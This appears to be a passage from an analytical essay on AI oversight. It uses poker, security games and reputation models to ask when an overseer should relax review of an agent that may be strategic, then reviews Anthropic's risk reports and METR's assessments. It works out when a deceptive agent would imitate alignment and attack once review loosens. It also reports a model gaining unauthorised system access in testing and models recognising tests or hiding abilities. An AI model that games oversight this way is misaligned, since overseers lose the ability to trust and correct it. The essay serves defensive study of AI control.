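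The method can be very slow. With the settings in the proof, a player facing the opponent who favours rock would not follow the learner in every round until about 925,000 rounds into a million-round match. In a match of 100 million rounds, it would take about 11 million. Müller and colleagues saw much faster progress in experiments with Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Within 1,000 rounds, the method was exploiting two weak opponents almost as well as possible, without the early losses of an ordinary learning algorithm.

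The steady gain also depends on the opponent not reacting. If the opponent goes back to equilibrium play as soon as you start to exploit it, you have nothing left to win. Müller and colleagues leave open how much a player can gain from opponents who adapt.

### Checking a strategy before playing it

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) presents the newest of these methods, a poker-playing program that adds a direct check by calculating the exploitability of each new strategy before using it.

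The program first needs evidence that the opponent is departing from equilibrium. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is meant for looking at the data once. If you look after every hand and stop when the interval excludes equilibrium play, chance alone will eventually give you a false alarm. Li and Huang use confidence sequences, which are wide enough to allow for continual checking. The program tracks 30 frequencies, such as how often the opponent folds a weak hand when facing a raise, and the chance that it ever wrongly flags any of them is at most 5%.

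The program flags a frequency only if the whole interval lies more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium figure, and it assumes the smallest departure that the interval allows. It then computes a restricted response for some value of *p* and calculates how much a perfect opponent could win against the complete strategy. If that amount exceeds a set budget, the program discards the strategy and tries a lower *p*.

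Li and Huang tested restricted responses in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game with six cards. Against one opponent that called too often, a restricted response with *p* at 0.5 captured 46% of the available gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability. That calculation used a perfect prediction of the opponent. Playing the best response in 46% of hands and the equilibrium in the rest would earn as much, but could be up to 46% as exploitable as the best response.

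In the main experiment, the program had to learn about each of 24 scripted opponents over 800 hands, with a budget of 0.15 chips a hand:

| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing rule | 0.034 | not reported |
| Best response in half of all hands | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, *p* fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Li and Huang's program | 0.209 | 0.150 |
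| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |

The program gained 6.2 times as much as the all-or-nothing rule, which plays the equilibrium with occasional probes until it has enough evidence to switch completely to a best response. That rule is a weak baseline, since it kept losing money on probes that never gave it enough evidence to decide, and it lost money to three opponents. The restricted response with a fixed *p* earned 92% as much as the program and also stayed within the budget, but only because 0.5 happened to be a good choice. In a smaller comparison, fixing *p* at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. So the extra profit came mostly from restricted responses, and the check mainly added assurance of staying within the budget.

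The program's main weakness is that it does nothing when it has little evidence. If an opponent truly takes an action 28% of the time and the equilibrium frequency is 10%, confirming the difference takes about 1,000 observations. Playing 800 hands supplied only 40 to 155 observations for each type of situation. In a test with 12 opponents who each made many small mistakes, the program acted against one after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000.

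The program can also miss large mistakes. In a bigger version of the game, Li and Huang found three opponents against whom a best response would win at least 1.3 chips a hand. The program won nothing from them in 800 hands because the situation in which they blundered came up too rarely. An overseer who needed this much evidence before relaxing a check would keep checking rare kinds of task, however well the agent handled them.

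### Where the guarantee comes from

The program checks a strategy's worst case against every way the opponent could play, so the check doesn't depend on the prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the program may miss a chance to profit, but its expected loss can't exceed its budget. In one test, an opponent made obvious mistakes and then switched to the best response once the program had adapted. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand, compared with 1.25 for a version without the budget.

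*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an earlier method that is safe in a weaker sense. The method builds a set of strategies that contains the opponent's real strategy with high probability, then picks a response that does well against the set. An opponent whose strategy is outside the set, perhaps because it has just changed its behaviour, can beat that response.

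An overseer can use an agent's record to choose among defences whose worst case it can accept, but it shouldn't use the record to decide what the worst case is. If it concludes that light review is safe because the agent has behaved well for a year, it is relying on a prediction about the agent. If it concludes that targeted review would limit the loss to 40 even if it is wrong about the agent, it is relying only on how well the review works.

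A check of this kind applies only to the complete strategy that the player will use. Li and Huang's proof requires that the strategy stay the same between the check and the play. If an overseer tests a monitor together with a team of reviewers and then halves the team, the overseer can no longer tell from the test how much it could lose.

### Evidence that safe play never reveals

Even a large amount of evidence can be misleading if the player's own strategy determines what it sees. In poker, a player who folds doesn't show their cards. Guo (2026) points out in *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* that estimating how often an opponent folds strong hands from shown hands alone will therefore always give zero, whatever the true rate is. Collecting more shown hands makes the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

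The player can fix this by occasionally playing so that every hand the opponent doesn't fold ends with the cards face up. Suppose the opponent is dealt a strong hand half the time, and it shows a strong hand in 30% of deals. It must have folded strong hands in 20% of deals, which is 40% of the strong hands it held.

Such probes can leave the player open to exploitation. Guo works out how often a player can reach an informative situation without exceeding a given limit on its worst-case loss. Raising the limit lets the player reach it more often, with diminishing returns. If the limit is zero, the player may never be able to reach some situations and so never learn about them. In a test with a million hands against an opponent who folded too often, safe probes raised the gain that the player could certify from 0.485 to 0.692.

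An overseer can learn about outputs it normally skips by reading a random sample of them, which takes time but adds no danger. Learning how an agent behaves under light review is harder, because the overseer has to actually use light review at least some of the time, with an agent that can't tell the difference. An overseer that won't accept any risk can't learn whether full review is necessary.

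### From card games to AI agents

These guarantees depend on a complete description of the game. The version of Leduc hold'em in Li and Huang's main experiment has 288 situations where a player might have to make a decision, and the worst-case check takes about three milliseconds. Johanson and colleagues had to calculate exploitability in a simplified version of Texas Hold'em, and the figure for the full game may differ. Nobody can list every action open to an AI agent with access to a computer, so nobody can calculate the value of the game or the exploitability of a defence.

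Testers can search for attacks instead, but a search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. If they find an attack that does 35 units of damage, the worst case is at least that bad. Even if they find nothing, it could be far worse than anything they tried. Jeary and Turrini's adjustment doesn't avoid this problem, because it requires knowing the worst case of the existing strategy.

An AI agent's aims are also only partly opposed to the overseer's, if they are opposed at all, so exploitability can measure a danger that doesn't exist. In the review example, light review has an exploitability of 70 even if the agent is aligned. The idea of a gift is also less useful than in poker, where a player who gives you chips has made a mistake, because an agent that does good work may be pursuing its own aims, whatever they are.

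Finally, the guarantees are about averages. Suppose the overseer keeps an account like Ganzfried and Sandholm's, and the agent behaves as an aligned one would. Full review guarantees a loss of at most 30 units a week, but the actual loss is 25, so the overseer adds 5 units to the account each week. After two weeks it has 10 units, enough to cover the exploitability of targeted review. It then switches to targeted review, loses only 5 units a week, and adds 25 to the account each week. By the end of the fifth week it has 85 units, enough to risk light review.

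If the agent turns out to be strategic and attacks in the sixth week, the overseer loses 100 units, bringing its total loss to 165. That is less than the 180 that full review guaranteed over six weeks, so by the standards of poker the overseer has taken no unjustified risk.

That reasoning is acceptable if a unit lost in the sixth week counts the same as a unit saved in the first, but not if the overseer can't recover from the loss, as with the theft of a company's most valuable secrets or a large number of deaths. No amount of saved review time makes up for a loss like that. An overseer facing such losses needs to limit what it can lose at any one time, and a good record shouldn't raise that limit.

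## When learning from an adversary is a weakness

If an adversary knows that the overseer is learning from its behaviour, it can choose what the overseer learns. Sometimes the learning is only wasted effort, because the overseer ends up with the defence a pessimist would have chosen at the start. But the overseer can also lose more than a pessimist would have, if it relaxes and the adversary then changes its behaviour.

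### Learning that achieves nothing

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. If an attack succeeds, the defender loses 1 and the attacker gains 3 at A or 1 at B. If the guard is at the attacked target, neither side gains or loses anything. The attacker can find out how often the guard protects each target, but not where the guard will be on the day of the attack.

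A defender who knows all this should guard A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. Either attack is then worth 3/4 to the attacker (1/4 × 3 for A and 3/4 × 1 for B). Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent attacker chooses the option the defender prefers, since the defender could make that option slightly better for the attacker with a tiny change in how often each target is guarded. The attacker therefore chooses A, and the defender's average payoff is −1/4.

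Now suppose the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants, so it tries different ways of dividing the guard's time and sees which target the attacker picks. The attacker can respond throughout as if A were worth only 1 to it. The defender then concludes that the attacker values the targets equally and guards each half the time. The attacker keeps choosing A, which is now worth 3/2 to it, and the defender's payoff falls to −1/2.

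An even split is also the defender's maximin strategy, which it could have worked out without watching the attacker. Gan and colleagues prove that in guarding games of this kind, an attacker that can imitate any aims can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play that strategy. If the strategy protects every target partially but none completely, one of the attacker's best lies is to pretend to want exactly what the defender most wants to avoid.

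*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) extends the analysis to any game in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. It proves that the follower can make a learning leader settle on any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin value. The follower can also efficiently compute which aims to pretend to have.

The follower can gain a lot from this. In a game based on one of their examples, the leader gets 1 if both players choose their first option and 0 otherwise. The follower's second option always gives it 0.01, while its first gives it 1 if the leader chooses its own second option and 0 otherwise. A leader who knows these payoffs chooses its first option 99% of the time, the most it can while still keeping the follower on its first option. The leader then gets 0.99 on average and the follower gets 0.01.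 If the follower acts as though its second option were worth 0.99, the leader has to cut its first option to 1% of the time, so the leader gets 0.01 on average and the follower gets 0.99.

Even then, the leader does no worse than its maximin value, which is 0 in this game. So a learner deceived in this way has wasted its effort but, apart from any losses while learning, is no worse off than a pessimist. It does better than the pessimist if the other side is honest or too simple to deceive it. This kind of deception is a weak argument against learning.

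But the protection depends on Gan and colleagues' stated assumption that the attacker keeps acting on its pretended aims after the defender has settled on a strategy. They note that an attacker could sometimes gain more by dropping the act. They leave this case out because the defender would then notice the deception, but an overseer may notice too late to prevent harm.

### Learning that makes things worse

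A strategic agent in the review example gains by seeming harmless, unlike the attacker in the guard example, which gained by seeming more hostile than it was.

Suppose the overseer starts with a prior of 0.90 for an aligned agent, 0.09 for an error-prone one and 0.01 for a strategic one, and leaves 5% of the probability open. In the worst case, the strategic agent's probability is then 5.95%. The overseer chooses targeted review and watches 50 tasks. An aligned agent completes each task cleanly with probability 0.99, and a strategic agent imitates it and so does the same. An error-prone agent completes each task cleanly with probability 0.90. All 50 tasks are clean, which happens about 60% of the time with an aligned or strategic agent and 0.5% of the time with an error-prone one.

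| | Before | After 50 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on aligned | 85.5% | 93.4% |
| Weight on error-prone | 8.55% | 0.08% |
| Weight on strategic | 5.95% | 6.5% |
| Expected loss, light review | 7.7 | 6.5 |
| Expected loss, targeted review | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Expected loss, full review | 25.4 | 25.3 |

The overseer now prefers light review, even though it considers a strategic agent slightly more likely than before. The clean tasks have ruled out only honest error. Without honest mistakes to catch, targeted review is worthwhile only if the chance of a strategic agent is above 7.7%, up from about 5.4%.

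The switch is reasonable by the overseer's own numbers, since it lowers the expected loss by about 0.8 units. But if the agent is strategic, the switch raises the loss from 40 under targeted review to 100 under light review, while a pessimist who stayed at full review would lose 30. The overseer would be seriously mistaken to think that the record had made a strategic agent less likely, since fifty thousand clean tasks would leave the weight on "strategic" at 6.5%.

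Here the overseer updates correctly, and the problem arises because the agent controls the evidence. This differs from the dynamic inconsistency of maxmin choosers, who can abandon a good plan even when nobody is trying to mislead them.

A defender can also lose by tracking an attacker's habits too closely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities*, describe a game with two targets in which the attacker hits either one or both in each round. Two defences matter, with these average payoffs for the defender:

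| | Single attack | Double attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the second target | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Guard the first target 1/3 of the time and the second 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

In each round, the defender uses whichever defence would have done best against all the attacks so far. The attacker repeats a cycle of ten double attacks and three single ones, timed so that the first defence has the better record just before each single attack and the second has the better record before nearly all the double ones. In at least 12 of every 13 rounds, the defender picks the worse defence for the attack that follows. It earns at most 4.5 per cycle, while sticking to either defence would have earned 6.75. A pessimist would have stuck to the second, because its lowest payoff is 0.50.

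More data doesn't help the defender, which loses at least 2.25 in every cycle however long the record grows. The attacker doesn't have to sacrifice anything either, because in this game a single attack is worth as much to it as a double one whenever the defender guards only the second target.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to add random noise to the record before choosing a defence, so that the attacker can't predict the choice. The defender's expected shortfall against the best fixed defence then grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With the constants in their theorem, this limit is about 14√*T* after *T* rounds. It is lower than the predictable defender's shortfall only after about 6,400 rounds, though the method may do much better in practice than the theorem guarantees.

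The remedy is less useful against an agent that is waiting for the overseer to relax, because it compares the defender's results with those of a fixed defence *facing the same attacks*. After a year of clean tasks under targeted review, light review looks like the best fixed defence, but a strategic agent would have attacked if the overseer had used light review.

### When it pays to imitate

Learning from behaviour weakens a defence if and only if the adversary chooses the evidence, the defence depends on that evidence, and the adversary gains more from the change in the defence than it gives up by imitating a harmless agent. An error-prone agent doesn't choose when to make mistakes, so the overseer can safely learn from them. An overseer that stays at full review is immune because nothing it sees changes the defence.

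The third condition depends partly on what the overseer does after an attack. In a version of the review example where the losses are weekly, a strategic agent wants to do as much total damage as possible. The overseer starts with targeted review, switches to light review after a certain number of clean weeks, and notices any attack after it happens. The agent can attack immediately and do 35 units of damage, or behave well until the overseer switches to light review and then do 100.

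| Overseer's response to an attack | Clean weeks needed to make waiting unprofitable |
|---|---|
| Keep the agent under targeted review | 2 |
| Move it to full review | 14 |
| Remove it | No number is enough |

In the first case, an agent that waits two weeks gives up three attacks of 35 units each, or 105 in total, for one attack of 100. Under full review, the agent can do only 5 units a week after its first attack, so it loses much less by waiting. If the overseer removes the agent after its first attack, the agent gets only one and should save it for the best moment.

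A firm response to attacks therefore gives a patient agent more reason to wait and keep a clean record in the meantime. This doesn't justify keeping an agent that has attacked, but it does mean that an overseer with a strict removal policy should be more suspicious of a clean record.

### Good behaviour as the price of a reputation

An agent that imitates an aligned one has to do the work an aligned agent would do. If it has to keep this up for as long as it is in use, the overseer may have little reason to object.

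Economists have studied this kind of imitation in a game about a chain store. A firm operates in a series of markets, and in each one a rival decides whether to enter. If the rival enters, the firm can share the market or start a price war that hurts both of them. The game theorist Reinhard Selten showed that if everyone knows the firm prefers sharing, it should never fight. In the last market, it has no later rivals to deter, so it shares. A fight in the second-last market therefore can't deter the last rival, so the firm shares there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier market.

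*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) adds a small chance that the firm is "strong", meaning that it prefers price wars. An ordinary firm now imitates a strong one until near the end, because each fight protects its reputation. In the paper's example, rivals who think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the firm is strong still stay out while more than ten markets remain.

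The example also shows when behaviour is informative. Suppose rivals start with a 10% probability that the firm is strong, and a rival gains 1/2 if the firm shares the market and loses 1/2 if it fights. While many markets remain, an ordinary firm would always fight, so a fight would leave the probability at 10%. With three markets left, an ordinary firm fights only a third of the time, and a fight raises the probability to 25%. An overseer's 50 clean tasks are like the early fights. They would be evidence about the agent's aims only if some strategic agents would have attacked by then.

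Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result for a firm that always loses by fighting but whose rivals aren't quite sure of this. They find that a reputation is worth more when the firm expects to use it more often and cares more about the future. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a sufficiently impatient firm stops imitating. If the firm gains 2 from each market where a rival stays out and loses 1 from each fight, it gives way at the first challenge whenever it values the next period less than a third as much as the present one.

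*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a case closer to oversight, in which one person has to decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. The other person becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate information or doing useful work, and may eventually gain more by exploiting that trust than by keeping it. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gains access by doing good work. It has most reason to betray the overseer when it expects little further benefit from being trusted or when a single opportunity is unusually valuable.

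So an overseer that relaxes as a model's good record grows may be most relaxed when the risk is highest. A good record gives little reason to expect a model to behave well in the last week before its developer replaces it, or the first time it gets access to something far more valuable than anything it has handled before.

The protection imitation gives depends on what the overseer can see. A price war is public, but an agent might do harm that reviewers don't recognise as harm, and then its reputation wouldn't suffer. The models also assume that the imitator thinks about the future, and an overseer may have little idea whether an AI model does.

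### Committing to a response rule

The attacker in the guard example succeeded because the defender always used whatever strategy seemed best given what it had learned. Gan and colleagues suggest that the defender commit to a rule for how it will respond to each thing it might learn.

Suppose the defender knows that the attacker values A at either 3 or 1. The defender announces that if the attacker acts as though A is worth 3, it will guard A three-quarters of the time and B one-quarter. If the attacker acts as though A is worth 1, it will guard A half the time and B only 49%, leaving the guard idle for the other 1%. An attacker that valued the targets equally would choose B. An attacker that valued A at 3 but pretended to value it at 1 would also have to choose B, and would get 0.51. It would get 0.75 by acting honestly, so it has no reason to lie, and the defender's payoff rises back to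 −0.25.

If the attacker values the targets equally, the idle guard lowers the defender's payoff only slightly, from −0.50 to −0.51. The rule is worth having if there is more than about a 4% chance that the attacker values A at 3.

But the defender has to choose the rule carefully. Gan and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler rule that always lowers B's protection by one percentage point. Against an honest attacker that values A at 3, the defender would then guard B 24% of the time. The attacker would choose B, because attacking B would be worth 0.76 to it and attacking A would be worth 0.75. The defender's payoff would be −0.76, which is worse than if the attacker had deceived it.

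Gan and colleagues also give an efficient method for finding the best rule when there is a finite list of possible attackers. They judge a rule by the share of the defender's payoff against an honest attacker that it preserves in the worst case. In simulated games with randomly generated attackers, defenders who ignored deception lost very little. They lost much more when the list always included an attacker whose aims were exactly opposed to the defender's, because the others could gain by imitating that attacker. The best rule recovered much of this loss, and sometimes nearly all of it. No rule can do better than maximin against an attacker whose aims really are exactly opposed.

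An overseer could use the same idea to discourage an agent from waiting to attack. Suppose the overseer removes any agent that attacks, and the developer has a 10% chance each week of replacing the agent for some other reason. An agent that waits *k* weeks for light review then expects to do 100 × 0.9^*k* units of damage. After nine weeks this is about 39, still more than the 35 it could do by attacking immediately, but after ten weeks it is slightly less than 35. So an overseer that commits to requiring ten clean weeks before relaxing gives the agent a reason to attack immediately, when it can do only 35 units of damage. If the agent is aligned, this policy uses 50 units of review.

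That calculation depends heavily on the agent's expectations. If the agent thinks the weekly chance of replacement is 5%, waiting ten weeks is worth about 60 units to it, so it waits and then does 100. If the rule is announced, a patient agent also knows exactly how long to behave. Commitment worked well in the guard example because the attacker had to keep up the act after the defender responded, but an agent waiting for light review can drop the act as soon as the light review begins.

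The overseer also has to keep its commitment when breaking it looks sensible. Once the defender concludes that the attacker values both targets equally, it would rather use its idle guard. Similarly, an overseer may be tempted to relax two weeks early after eight clean weeks, and an agent that expects this will wait until then.

### Relying on evidence the agent cannot choose

The 50 clean tasks didn't help the overseer tell aligned agents from strategic ones, because both were equally likely to produce them. The overseer could learn much more from a test that the two pass at different rates. Suppose an aligned agent passes the test 99% of the time, but a strategic agent passes only half the time because it can't tell the test from a real opportunity. One pass would lower the probability that the agent is strategic from 6.5% to 3.4%, and three independent passes would lower it to 0.9%.

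But the overseer has to know how often strategic agents pass. If they recognise the test more often and pass 90% of the time, three passes lower the probability only to about 5%. If they always recognise it and behave as an aligned agent would, the test provides no more evidence than another clean task. Some real models seem to behave differently when they recognise a test, so an overseer can't assume that its tests work. It could try the tests on models that researchers have deliberately given hidden aims, although these may be easier to catch than models that developed such aims unnoticed.

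Another approach is to gather evidence about the defence instead of the agent. For example, the overseer could improve the automated checks used in light review and measure how many planted harmful outputs they catch. If the better checks cut the total loss a strategic agent causes under light review from 100 to 60, targeted review would be worthwhile only above a 20% chance that the agent is strategic. At a 6.5% chance, the overseer could then use light review without having learned anything about the agent's aims, and the agent could not have produced that evidence by behaving well.

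This seems the most reliable reason to relax, although the planted outputs cover only the kinds of harm that the testers thought of.

### Limiting what each relaxation exposes

The overseer can also relax in small steps. *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses long-term partnerships in which each partner is unsure whether the other will cooperate or betray them. The most efficient partnerships generally start with low stakes and raise them over time. This quickly separates good partners from bad ones, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. The paper contrasts this quick separation with the outcome when the partners can renegotiate, which suggests an overseer should be wary of speeding up the schedule just because things are going well.

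Suppose the overseer moves 5% of the agent's work from targeted to light review each week, and the damage the agent can do rises evenly from 35 to 100 units over 20 weeks. Waiting one week raises the possible damage to 38.25 units, but a 10% chance of replacement lowers its expected value to the agent to 34.4, so the agent does better to attack at once, as it did under the ten-week rule. Reviewing an aligned agent also costs a similar total, 52.5 units instead of 50.

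Small steps help when the overseer has misjudged the agent's patience. If the weekly chance of replacement is actually 5%, the agent waits under both rules. It then does 100 units of damage under the ten-week rule, but can do only about 64 under the gradual schedule, where its best time to attack is after nine weeks. Larger steps protect less. With steps of 10% a week, even an agent with a 10% weekly chance of replacement would wait four weeks and do 61 units.

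These figures are based on the assumption that possible damage grows in proportion to the share of work under light review, which may be badly wrong. If the agent can do all 100 units of damage in one lightly reviewed task, the overseer is fully exposed as soon as it moves the first 5% of tasks to light review. Limiting the number of such tasks won't protect the overseer, so it needs to limit what the agent can reach or change at each step.

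## How developers and evaluators have set their level of caution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not know whether the model could seriously help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It used stronger safeguards than it had before, and explained why in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

Under the company's policy, a model crossed the threshold for this danger if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use such weapons. The policy required the stronger safeguards for models above the threshold and for any model that Anthropic had not yet shown to be well below it. Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on related tests, and some outside testers said it was different in kind from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger,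 so it applied the safeguards. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, it had already decided to protect its next most advanced model even if the protection turned out to be unnecessary, partly to get practice.

Anthropic gave no probability, but its reasoning resembles a robust Bayesian's. It acted on the more worrying end of what it found plausible and chose a precaution that would lose fairly little if the worry was mistaken. A minimax overseer would probably have withheld the model, since Anthropic expected the new safeguards to have flaws.

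The decision also depended on which threats Anthropic set out to counter. Anthropic assumed that making such a weapon takes a long time and often goes wrong, so an attacker would need help repeatedly. It therefore designed the safeguards to block methods that could reliably get dangerous answers to many questions, and made no special effort to hide single facts that anyone can look up. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. The measures against theft of the model were meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups, but not the best-equipped governments.

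Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It did not offer to remove them after a year without attacks, which makes sense because a lack of attacks would be little evidence of what the model could do. But test results are better evidence for caution than against it, because a model can hide an ability much more easily than it can fake one. Low scores are therefore reassuring only if the model tried to do well, whereas high scores are alarming even if it was behaving strategically.

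The rule has since become looser. The version of the policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on an overall judgement of risk than on whether a model has crossed a threshold, according to a summary by harshitrathod.pages.dev (2026). An overall judgement can take in more evidence, but outsiders will find it harder to say when the company should have become more careful. For example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low, but also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

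### One model, two levels of caution

Under the 2025 safeguards, organisations that Anthropic had vetted could already get exemptions from some of the classifiers, though Anthropic kept monitoring them and could turn the classifiers back on. In June 2026, it built the distinction between vetted organisations and other users into its products by releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of one model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also reserve the lighter safeguards for approved organisations. When a cybersecurity request to Fable 5 triggered the classifiers, it went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that Fable 5 was about as capable as Opus 4.8 on such work.

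This is ordinary Bayesian reasoning with a different prior for each group of users. Suppose a safeguard does 0.01 units of harm to a typical user and 10 units to a virologist, but prevents 100,000 units of harm if the user is malicious. It is worth applying to the typical user if the chance of malice is above one in 10 million, and to the virologist if it is above one in 10,000. If vetting lowers the chance that a virologist is malicious from one in 2,000 to one in 100,000, the safeguard is no longer worth applying to virologists who pass.

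An adversary can also try to get around vetting, for example by taking over an approved organisation's account. The low probability is therefore only as reliable as the vetting and any monitoring that follows.

Vetting users also doesn't establish the model's aims. If the model behind Fable and Mythos were misaligned, it would face fewer safeguards when an honest biologist used Mythos than when a stranger used Fable. Keeping a model private has a similar limit. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and did not plan to release it. Withholding the model protects the public from its misuse, but Anthropic thinks a misaligned model is more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through use by customers.

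### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's assessments of misalignment began with the pilot report of October 2025, in which Bowman and colleagues rated the risk from Claude Opus 4 as very low but not negligible. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complicated sabotage without getting caught. They did not think these two points were enough, so they also examined the ways sabotage might lead to a catastrophe.

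METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the rating after seeing unpublished evidence. It fully accepted that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks, but only mostly accepted that the model could not hide its reasoning and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main objection was that a model might act on a bad aim without spelling it out in the written reasoning that monitors read. It thought this unlikely in Opus 4, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. METR also asked Anthropic to state which evidence would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. The 2025 safeguards decision had done this for a narrower question.

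In March 2026, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", this time for Claude Opus 4.6, but with more reservations. It suspected that the model's ability to recognise tests had weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment, which had also missed some minor misbehaviour. METR said its confidence came partly from the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

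That record later proved incomplete. In August, Anthropic discovered that an early version of Opus 4.6 had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system in January, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had left out the relevant ones. A second search covered about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. The January incident happened in testing, so METR was not wrong about public use. But METR had relied partly on the absence of known incidents, before Anthropic had discovered this one.

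By April, Anthropic rated the risk from its new Mythos Preview model as very low but higher than for earlier models. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* points out that Anthropic called Mythos both its best-aligned model so far and the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Anthropic also admitted to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

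The rating rose to "low" in August. Anthropic later confirmed the change and attributed it to greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company had become less sure of its reasons for thinking its models lacked dangerous aims and, as a robust Bayesian would, raised the rating without concluding that they had such aims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the risk by kind of misalignment:

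| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's estimate | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some situations | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across most situations | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

Two further claims are that Anthropic has thought of the important ways harm could come about, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned.

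The strategic agent in the review example is closest to the last row, where the safeguards get their weakest rating. The low overall risk therefore depends heavily on Anthropic's judgment that this kind of misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic bases that judgment on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce misaligned models, the way it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It doesn't consider any of these enough alone, but thinks each makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

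The four kinds of evidence are less reassuring together if they could all fail for the same reason. Suppose the chance that a model is pervasively misaligned starts at 10%, and each kind of evidence would look reassuring 30% of the time even if the model were misaligned. If the four are independent and all look reassuring, the chance falls to about 0.1%. If one cause, such as the model being good at hiding, would make all four look reassuring at once, it falls only to about 3%. Anthropic partly recognises this in its first claim, which is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks on them. If that claim is wrong, much of the other evidence is weaker too.

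METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

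The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change.

Their verdict is less contradictory than it sounds. A colleague might tell the overseer that the chance of a strategic agent is 1%, then admit that the same method would probably have given 1% even if the truth were 10%. The overseer can accept 1% as a best guess and still have no good reason to exclude 10% from the range of probabilities it considers. In the review example, including 10% is enough to move a robust Bayesian from light to targeted review.

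### What still holds if the model is strategic

One argument that a model is safe is that it is unable to do serious harm, which limits the damage it would do if it were strategic. This differs from the argument that the model has behaved well, which is supposed to lower the probability that it is strategic.

The review example can show how much this matters. Leave out error-prone agents again, and suppose that a strategic agent's attempts succeed only some of the time, at the same rate under light and targeted review:

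| Share of attempts that succeed | Chance of a strategic agent that justifies targeted review |
|---|---|
| 100% | above 7.7% |
| 50% | above 15.4% |
| 20% | above 38.5% |
| 5% | none, even if it is certain |

If attempts succeed 5% of the time, a strategic agent does 5 units of damage on average under light review. Under targeted review, the overseer loses 6.75 units, 5 from the review itself and 1.75 from the agent's damage. So an overseer that is certain its agent is strategic could still reasonably choose light review.

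Inability is therefore the best argument for current models, but it will stop holding as models improve. If the next model succeeds half the time, the overseer must again consider whether it is strategic, and may have no better evidence than before. Evidence of inability is also getting harder to obtain, because a test that a model passes easily cannot show the limits of its abilities. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

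A strategic model might also pretend to be less able than it is. Bowman and colleagues thought this would mostly be against its interests, since developers give weaker models less to do and fewer chances for sabotage. METR disagreed in its 2025 review, because a model might want to mislead researchers about the trend in capabilities while it waited for a better opportunity. METR also thought that Anthropic had said too little about its training to show that pretending would be difficult. An argument that a model is unable to do harm is therefore safer when it also rests on evidence of a kind the model has little reason or chance to distort.

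Good behaviour is much weaker evidence about a model's alignment than bad behaviour, because a strategic model can imitate an aligned one. This is one reason the 2026 incidents deserved more weight than the quiet months before them.

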